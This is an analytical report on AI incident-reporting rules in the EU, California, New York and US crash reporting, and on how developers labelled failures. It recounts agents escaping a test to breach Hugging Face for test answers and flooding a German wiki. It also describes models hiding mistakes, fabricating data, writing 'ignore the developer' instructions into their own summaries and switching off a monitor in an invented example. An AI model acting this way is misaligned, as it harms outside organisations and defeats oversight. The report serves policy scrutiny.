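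The Commission interprets the clause on fundamental rights as covering only serious infringements, although the clause does not contain the word "serious". In its view, only infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale should be reportable, such as a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. A provider could therefore treat a pattern of discrimination as isolated errors, each too small to report. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same failure across many people or deployments counts as one incident or many.

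The provider also helps to set the standard for a malfunction. The Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's technical documentation states, so a provider that promised less is held to a lower standard. This loophole is limited, because the Commission also lists plain misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions.

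The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, which makes it hard to build a reporting procedure around them. A company that misclassifies an event may therefore simply have misread the definition.

### User error and misuse

The words "directly or indirectly" seem to cover almost everything. The Commission's test of causation is whether the harm would probably have happened without the incident or malfunction. In one of its examples, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. In another, a system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan. Both events count, even though a human takes the last step.

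The next paragraph of the draft narrows this considerably by limiting causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

Suppose a dispatcher types a caller's age as 7 instead of 70, and an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack near the bottom of the queue. The caller dies. With a correct ranking, the ambulance would have come in time, so the event passes the causation test. But the provider can call the typing mistake an unexpected user error, and then it has nothing to report. An investigator might object that dispatchers mistype numbers every day and that the software could have flagged a heart attack in a seven-year-old.

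Whether a mistake must be reported depends on whether it was "unexpected", but the Commission does not explain whose expectations count. If the provider's count, a provider that listed few possible mistakes in its risk assessment would have more unexpected ones, and so fewer incidents to report, than one that had thought about them carefully.

EU medical device law avoids this problem by expressly including "use-error due to ergonomic features" in its definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote to the same draft. The OECD's definition also covers the use of AI systems, which Article 3(49) does not mention.

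Guidance cannot change the Act, and Article 3(49) contains no exception for users' mistakes, so a court could well decide that the Commission has read the article too narrowly. Until then, a provider's lawyer can cite the Commission's draft to argue that an incident caused by "user error" need not be reported. Calling an incident "misuse" protects the provider less, because the rule still covers foreseeable misuse, such as the published base-64 trick.

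### When the clock starts

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These systems include AI in certain regulated products and in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the ranking of emergency calls. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several member states.

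The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of a *serious incident*, and an event only counts as one if the AI system helped to cause the harm. If a provider decides, sincerely or because it is convenient, that the dispatcher alone caused the death, it can say that it is not aware of any serious incident and that the 10 days therefore never began.

Some provisions make relabeling harder. A provider may send an incomplete first report, and the Commission wants one by the second day if it is still unclear whether a disruption is irreversible. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission says these alterations include software updates and changes to log files. But a provider that has concluded that user error caused the event sees no serious incident to investigate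 and will probably keep updating the system as usual.

The deployer may be a better check. Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident has 24 hours to inform the provider and must then inform the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. In the dispatch case, the deployer is the emergency service, which employs the person the provider is blaming and so has a strong reason to describe the event as a system failure. The authority could then receive two contradictory accounts, which would at least help it decide what to investigate.

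### Events that go to another regulator

EU lawmakers also chose to keep some events under older reporting rules. Paragraphs 9 and 10 of *Article 73* limit what some providers must report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. This applies to providers of AI medical devices and to providers in sensitive fields that already have equivalent reporting duties. They report other harm under the older rules.

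The Commission's draft applies this to AI systems that help to run roads and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Cybersecurity law already requires an early warning of significant disruptions there within 24 hours, so the AI Act's two-day deadline for infrastructure would have little left to cover. An earlier passage of the draft still treats some of the same disruptions as serious incidents under the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the later passage. Reporting under cybersecurity law is faster and conceals nothing, but the regulator receives a notice of an interrupted service, which someone searching for AI failures may not recognise as one.

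AI built into cars, aircraft and marine equipment is outside Article 73 altogether. AI built into machinery has also been outside it since July 2026, but the Commission must add similar reporting requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

### Does Article 73 bind anyone yet?

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of its law on high-risk systems, but not the reporting duty in Article 73. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it follows the Act's general start date, which Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an updated copy of the clause, gives as 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's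 *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of regulation, lists the duty as applying since that day to providers of AI in some regulated products.

On a literal reading of two other provisions, however, Article 73 is in force but binds almost nobody until December 2027. The test for whether a system is high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. And under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that reached the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly after that date. This condition covers every high-risk system on sale in December 2026.

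The exemption may last much longer than the postponement. If a provider sold one unit before the date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt unless the design changes significantly. A provider that calls each update minor can keep its system, and any incident the system causes, outside the Act for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

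### Models with systemic risk

Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable or so widely used that they could do harm on a large scale. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. But Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI *systems*, and a model is one component of a system. A voluntary code of practice fills this gap, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance.

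act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide for providers, sets out the code's deadlines. They resemble those of Article 73 but add a category for cybersecurity.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
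| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

A company cannot avoid the five-day category by calling the event a security matter. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines the exfiltration of weights broadly enough to include a model that copies out its own. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The company can still argue that the breach was not "serious", or was only a near miss. Near misses need no separate report. The company mentions them only as supporting data, where a pattern of them seems connected to a serious incident.

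The code handles misuse better than the draft guidance for high-risk systems does. The provider's root cause analysis must describe the inputs, the model's outputs and any failure or circumvention of the safeguards. A provider that blames a malicious user therefore still has to explain how the user got past the safeguards. This explanation can come late, because the first report may omit it. Updates follow every four weeks, and the final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved. The code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures, so the provider has a good deal of control over when the 60 days begin.

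The code makes it harder for signatories to claim that they did not know about an incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it requires them to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents.

When the Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025, it said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make accurate labeling less risky, though act legal considers it an open question whether the principle will hold in practice. The Commission's assurance might not stop a claimant from using the report in a lawsuit.

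The label "research finding" has a stronger legal basis. Article 2(8), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. According to act legal, however, the reporting duties for models with systemic risk apply across the whole lifecycle, not only at deployment. The exemption and these lifecycle-wide duties are hard to reconcile if an unreleased model does damage during a test, and a developer that wants to avoid reporting the damage has at least a respectable argument.

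A company that builds both the model and the product on top of it will generally report serious incidents in high-risk uses to the AI Office instead of a national authority. When overseeing such products, the AI Office can inspect the company's premises, order it to keep its data, and fine it for giving misleading answers to a request for information. But the AI Office has little reason to request information about an event it has never heard of.

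### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers the developers of the most powerful models, which it calls frontier models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers four events:

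- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception inside an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

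The injury requirement excludes more events than any label could. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt, although the same theft can start the five-day reporting clock in Europe. Neither is a loss of control in which a model only destroys data, unless the destruction is catastrophic. For a sense of that scale, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

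Deception of the developer is the only event on the list that can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and its classification is the most dependent on how people describe the event. The category excludes a model that openly ignores an instruction, and one that misleads a customer's staff but not the developer. The developer is also the first to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

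The exception for evaluations is sensible, because researchers set up tests to provoke deception so that they can study it, and having to report every time a test succeeded would discourage them. The exception is also worded fairly narrowly, so the rule still covers a model that deceives its developer during an ordinary coding test. But the developer designed the test and wrote its description, and tests often serve several purposes. A company that didn't want to report could say afterwards that its coding test was also meant to find out whether the model would cheat. A dated test plan would usually show whether that was true, if a regulator knew to ask for it.

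New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The amended act adopts California's definition, so the same events fall outside the definition in both states. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of its reports in 2027. Until it does, the public has no official record of how developers apply the definition.

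### The OECD's alternative

The OECD's common reporting framework, a voluntary standard from 2025, lets reporters choose human error as a possible cause of an incident, alongside others such as overreliance on the system and intentional misuse. Someone who chooses human error is still filing an AI incident, whereas under the Commission's draft the same finding can mean that there is no incident to file.

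In the dispatch case, the OECD's approach would produce a record of the death with the typing mistake among its causes. The reporter might still pick the wrong cause, and nobody is obliged to file. But correcting a wrong cause in an existing record is easier than discovering that a record is missing. The Commission says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible, so it may still change the paragraph on user error.

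### Who chooses the first label

All of these rules rely on a company to notice an event and decide what it is. According to its governance framework, OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's support ticket, a regulator or the press. It then uses an internal response plan to decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the root cause and contain the damage. The company also analyses whether any law requires a report and, if it concludes that one does, sends the relevant information to the authorities.

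OpenAI decides whether an event qualifies under its response plan, how severe it is and whether it is reportable. If the company decides that an event doesn't qualify, it may never analyze whether the law requires a report. It has reduced this risk by giving the plan a broad scope, with definitions "optimized for operational decision-making", so staff can catch a reportable event without knowing the statutes. A second plan covers cybersecurity incidents, some of which are also reportable, so a theft of model weights and a deceptive model might go to different teams that classify incidents differently. The framework does not name the team that decides whether an incident is reportable, or mention any outside review when the decision is that it is not.

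It would be hard for anyone but the company to make the first decision about whether an event is reportable. Only the company has the logs in the first days, and a regulator that received every support ticket would have too many to review. As a result, regulators mostly see events that a company has already judged reportable. None of these rules requires companies to list the events they considered but did not report.

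### The ways out, rule by rule

The examples in this table are invented. In some, the event really is outside the rule, and in others the company has stretched the label to cover the event.

| Rule | Trigger | Way out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, with the draft guidance | A high-risk system directly or indirectly causes a listed harm | "Unexpected user error" | A technician enters a lift's load in pounds instead of kilograms, the AI controller accepts it, and a passenger is badly hurt. The provider blames the technician. |
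| AI Act, Article 3(49), infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | "Temporary outage" | An AI system stops a region's trains for two days, and every line reopens undamaged. The label is correct. |
| AI Act, Article 3(49), fundamental rights | Infringement on a large scale | "Isolated errors" | A credit-scoring system rejects 4,000 people from one district. The provider closes 4,000 separate complaints. |
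| AI Act, Article 111(2) | Significant design change to an older high-risk system | "Minor update" | In 2028 a provider replaces the model inside its hiring system and records the change as maintenance. |
| AI Act, Article 2(8) | System or model is on the market or in service | "Testing" | A bank scores real loan applicants with an unfinished system and calls it a laboratory trial. |
| Code of practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | "Near miss" | A model copies its weights to an outside server. Staff delete the copy within an hour and record a near miss, although the weights had left. |
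| SB 53 and RAISE, weights and loss of control | Death or bodily injury | "No injury" | A developer cannot stop its model from wiping the records of 300 companies. Nobody is hurt, and the losses come to $40 million. |
| SB 53 and RAISE, deception | A model deceives its developer outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | "Evaluation" | During a speed test, a model switches off its monitor and hides this from staff. The developer later describes the exercise as a deception test. |
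| OECD framework | Any AI incident, whatever its cause | No duty to file | A school discovers that its grading system has marked down 60 pupils because of their names. It corrects the grades and files nothing. |

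## How have AI developers labelled their own failures?

Twice in 2026, OpenAI's agents did things on other organisations' websites that OpenAI had not asked for. OpenAI treated one event as a security incident and explained it publicly five days after the victim announced it. It treated the other as misalignment, meaning the agents had departed from what their developer intended, and said nothing publicly until outside researchers published their findings.

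### "Misalignment": the German wiki

DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Then, over about two months from May 2026, AI agents added between 15,000 and 18,000 posts, depending on the published count. The agents used the wiki as a message board to exchange answers and tips for tasks on which OpenAI was testing them.

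Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They published a report on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* describes the circumstantial evidence the researchers used to trace the agents to OpenAI. About half of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly. OpenAI confirmed the link the next day.

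The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already shared. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company also conceded that it was past time to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". The weakness of the "research finding" label is that OpenAI had told the public that its models sometimes behave like this, but not that they had done so on a particular website in May.

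Two people inside OpenAI told Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters that company officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the other incident, a breach of the company Hugging Face. Four people said that some investigators had wanted to look into a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false and said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

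Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, points out that OpenAI did not say when it learned of the wiki. The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI probably knew by about July, well before any outsider did.

OpenAI also disputed a claim by Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to a hacking attempt. The Next Web accepts that the two incidents were different, because the Hugging Face breach had security consequences for another company, while the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding. That distinction is partly fair, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the wiki or did measurable damage. But the wiki's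 moderator started deleting the agents' pages in June, so the incident did make work for someone outside OpenAI.

"Misalignment" is an accurate label for what happened, and in some ways a frank one. The evidence of a strategic motive is OpenAI's silence. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to ask whether the company knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. OpenAI argues that the industry has no standard for volunteering such information, but that is less persuasive when the two members had asked for it. Still, no public evidence shows who chose the label, or whether they chose it to avoid publicity.

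### "Security incident" and "misunderstanding"

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had been running an internal test of the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

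OpenAI followed the usual procedure for a security incident, and the label clearly fits. But the company also had much less choice than it did with the wiki, which was nearly abandoned and had no press office. Hugging Face had detected the breach itself, held its own records and had already publicly disclosed it.

An accurately labeled account can still be incomplete. OpenAI's August report on the breach mentioned only "agents", while outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research put the number at about 700, according to *OpenAI report says its network was hacked*, a Reuters article. OpenAI agreed with their figure. It had invited the investigators and set the terms of their review, which Nolan describes as narrow. They had a few days on site and could examine roughly the week of the breach. Their scope excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued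 after that week.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Anthropic’s AI also affects external services during testing*, it blamed "a misunderstanding" that had left the test environment connected to the internet. This resembles Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage, except that Anthropic was describing a mistake in its own set-up. The misunderstanding explains how the models could reach real organisations, but it doesn't settle whether they had any sign that their targets were real. Anthropic said openly that Claude had done the hacking, so anyone looking for AI failures can find the event.

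### Did the companies have to report any of this?

The Hugging Face breach may not count as a critical safety incident under US state law. Arnold and Llerena assessed it under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define the term identically. The breach caused no injury or catastrophic damage, so it could qualify only under the category for a model that deceives its developer, and they found every part of that category arguable. The agents did get around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may just have been using every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply. The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the breach was far from causing mass casualties.

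They also point out that the reporting requirement is circular. The law requires a report only if a model deceived its developer or revealed a higher risk, but the developer often needs a thorough investigation to tell whether either happened, and the report is meant to prompt that investigation. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than a date and a short summary.

European law covers more, but how it applies to these events is unsettled. Officials told Foo (2026) that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had also received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, though its spokesperson would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", because the AI Act requires such reports without undue delay. The date would also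 help explain OpenAI's motives. If the report arrived in July, OpenAI had kept the event from the public but not from its regulator, but if it arrived in September, after the Reuters story, the label had kept the event from the regulator as well.

OpenAI has not said publicly which duty it was meeting. It has signed the EU's code of practice, but a wiki full of unwanted posts does not fit neatly into any of the events for which the code sets a deadline. A second gap, according to the same article, is that the duties apply to models on the market. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal and never released. It is not publicly known whether the same is true of the model behind the wiki agents.

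The EU AI Act's research exemption does not cover real-world testing. Lawmakers apparently did not foresee a laboratory test accidentally becoming a real-world one. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world.

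Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. I think the Commission's reading of internal use is more sensible for these events, because the people whose systems an agent breaks into suffer equally whether or not the model is on sale. But that reading stretches the word "market" considerably, and a court might not accept it.

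The Commission has not yet settled the point. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, and that the Office then sent both companies formal requests for information. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

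The expected investigations concern Hugging Face and the three organisations that Claude hacked, but not the wiki incident. Regulators are therefore pursuing the events described as hacks, while the one described as misalignment has led only to a filed report, as far as is publicly known. The label may not be the reason, since breaking into a company's systems is more serious than flooding an old website with posts.

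### OpenAI's own rules for reporting misalignment

On 16 September OpenAI published the standard it had promised, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". Fried and Sabin (2026) explain the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. They publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, and later if it needs a larger one. OpenAI may issue an early notice while it investigates, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

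The slow track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. The wiki and Hugging Face cases would probably both have been handled that way, so the short deadlines apply mainly to events that stayed inside the company or affected few people outside it.

The six events show that a single failure can have many names. The second column of the table gives another label that a company could plausibly have used for each one.

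| What the models did | Another plausible label |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model put instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. | Research finding |
| During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and made up missing historical data. | Routine bug |
| A model looked for exposed access keys in public code, then invented earnings data that it could not retrieve. | Security matter |
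| On two occasions, models uploaded task material to public file-hosting services without asking the user. | Data leak |
| Models exchanged answers through an internal software repository during training. | Flaw in the training set-up |
| Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting, despite instructions to use only local files. | Configuration error |

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing these events, because no outsider seems to have known about them and several would have passed as ordinary defects. However, OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. Both can be true if staff noticed the older incidents late. In that case, a six-day deadline would not have helped much, because most of the delay came before anyone flagged the incidents.

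The main objection to the framework is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. Its employees flag cases, its teams review them, and an employee who disagrees with the reviewers can appeal to senior leadership. But according to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders were among those who had known about the wiki and said nothing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that lawmakers should expand existing laws instead. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, wants the AI Office to get access to models and run its own evaluations rather than rely on companies' reports.

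OpenAI says it favours transparency when an incident's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Until those criteria exist, an outsider can't easily show that the company broke its own rule by not disclosing an event. The deadlines are easier to check, because researchers who find another wiki can at least ask when an employee first flagged it and which track it was on.

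"Misalignment" can also be the more comfortable label for a developer, because it attributes a failure to an unsolved scientific problem that every laboratory shares. Many security experts, however, have said that basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, gave Fried and Sabin both explanations: the models had improved faster than the company expected, and there were also things it could change internally. A record that gave only the first explanation would be incomplete in the same way as one that listed only "user error".

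### "Misuse": the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that any harm came at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. It cited terms of use that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

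The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was accusing the boy of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT the way it was built to work. The parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If that is accurate, OpenAI's systems had detected the use that its lawyers later called unforeseeable.

OpenAI's public statements also make "unforeseeable" hard to defend. On the day Raine's parents sued, the company published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Raine died before either statement, but someone at the company had probably expected distressed people to confide in a chatbot.

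The user may well have broken some of the terms, so "misuse" could be accurate. But the label is incomplete by the three-question test, because the use was foreseeable and a different design might have responded better. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, two months before it filed its answer. Like Amazon's new peer review, the controls addressed a cause that the company's label left out.

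A court filing is weaker evidence of relabeling than an incident record would be, because defence lawyers tend to list every defence they might need. A defendant that leaves one out may lose the right to raise it later. OpenAI's answer to the complaint shows which label it wanted a court to consider, but it is little evidence of how the company's engineers classified the event.

A misuse defence would help a developer less if a state sued it for presenting its chatbot as safer than it was. Such a case would depend much more on what the company said and knew about its safeguards than on whether a particular user broke its terms.

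### "Misuse" and "bug": Grok's images

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

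X and Musk held users responsible. In early January 2026 both warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In mid-January Musk wrote that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok obviously did not generate images spontaneously but only at users' request. He added in the same post that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, and that the company would fix any such bug immediately. He therefore labelled the same kind of event as misuse when referring to the user's request and as a bug when referring to Grok's compliance with it.

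The users who asked for these images misused Grok, and some of them probably committed crimes. But xAI had ample warning. In August 2025 it had launched a "spicy" setting for its image and video generator, and a reporter for The Verge found that the setting produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but left it available. Within a week, the company announced technical measures to stop Grok's X account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Those measures would have been useful in December. The label "misuse" accurately describes what users did but omits xAI's decision to release the tool without that safeguard.

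### "Unauthorized modification": the rogue employee

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or software. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation. The company said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies and values. xAI did not name the person or describe any consequences for them.

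Critics noticed that Musk, xAI's owner, had often made similar claims about South Africa, and some suspected that the instruction reflected his views. No public evidence establishes who wrote it, but xAI acknowledged that the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised additional checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and it began publishing Grok's prompts.

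Calling the failure an "unauthorized modification" attributes it to one person's disobedience, but a company that lets one person rewrite a public chatbot's instructions also has a process problem. xAI had reason to know this from an incident in February 2025, when Grok's prompt briefly told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. "Rogue employee" may be a fair finding after one such event, but the lack of a control on prompt changes is the better explanation once a second occurs within three months.

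After Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025, xAI blamed an update to code that fed the chatbot its instructions and stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk also said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too easy to manipulate. But xAI had decided in May to publish Grok's system prompts, so reporters could see that the company had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. This gave outsiders evidence they could use to question the company's account.

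### Only disputed labels come to light

Outsiders could challenge these labels because they had evidence the developers did not control. The wiki kept its edit history, Hugging Face had its own records, the Raine family had the conversations, and Grok posted its replies publicly. In the Kiro case, the evidence came from four employees. If a failure leaves no trace outside the company and no employee speaks up, nobody disputes the label, so these cases cannot show how often developers mislabel their failures.

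The bias also works against the companies. Newspapers don't report when a developer correctly labels an event "user error". Suppose one developer mislabels 5 of every 100 failures and another mislabels 50, and the public hears of three cases from each, all disputed. The two developers would look equally unreliable.

OpenAI's six reports come closest to an exception, because the company published them before anyone outside it had found the events. But OpenAI also chose which events to report, so to judge how it applies the label, an outsider would need to know how many events its employees flagged and how many of those its reviewers decided not to publish.

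## What do crash reports for automated driving show?

A developer's duty to report an event often depends on its own judgement of the cause, such as whether it calls the event misalignment or misuse. American crash reporting mostly avoids this problem. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued a Standing General Order requiring 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. It is now one of the longest-running mandatory reporting schemes for AI-driven products. The duty to report depends on how bad the crash was and whether the system had just been in use, not on who was to blame.

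### Who reports which crashes

The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Only the companies on NHTSA's list have to report, and in May 2026 there were 106.

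NHTSA has amended the order several times. In 2023 it extended the reporting deadline for some robotaxi crashes without serious injuries from one day to five, a change the industry had wanted from early on, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A summary by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this version as a significant easing of the order.

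| Outcome of the crash | Deadline before June 2025 | Deadline since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment only | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving systems, no report for Level 2 |
| Lesser property damage (automated driving systems only) | Monthly | Monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car crashed alone or struck something |

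The deadline starts when the company receives "notice", which can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. An allegation counts as notice, so a company cannot wait until it has verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment also ended the monthly report that companies had to file even when they had no crashes. That report was useful because a company that wrongly reported no crashes had made a false statement, while a company that files nothing can say it had not heard of any.

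In May 2026 NHTSA asked for permission to continue the scheme for three more years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it answered public comments and left every threshold unchanged. It refused to require reports of near misses, because of the burden on companies, but it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

Since 2025, a company that wrongly labels an automated driving system as Level 2 could avoid reporting a crash that led only to a vehicle being towed. NHTSA acknowledges on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page that companies have sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. Because these past errors went in both directions, they suggest confusion more than strategy.

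### Why the system counts as on for 30 seconds

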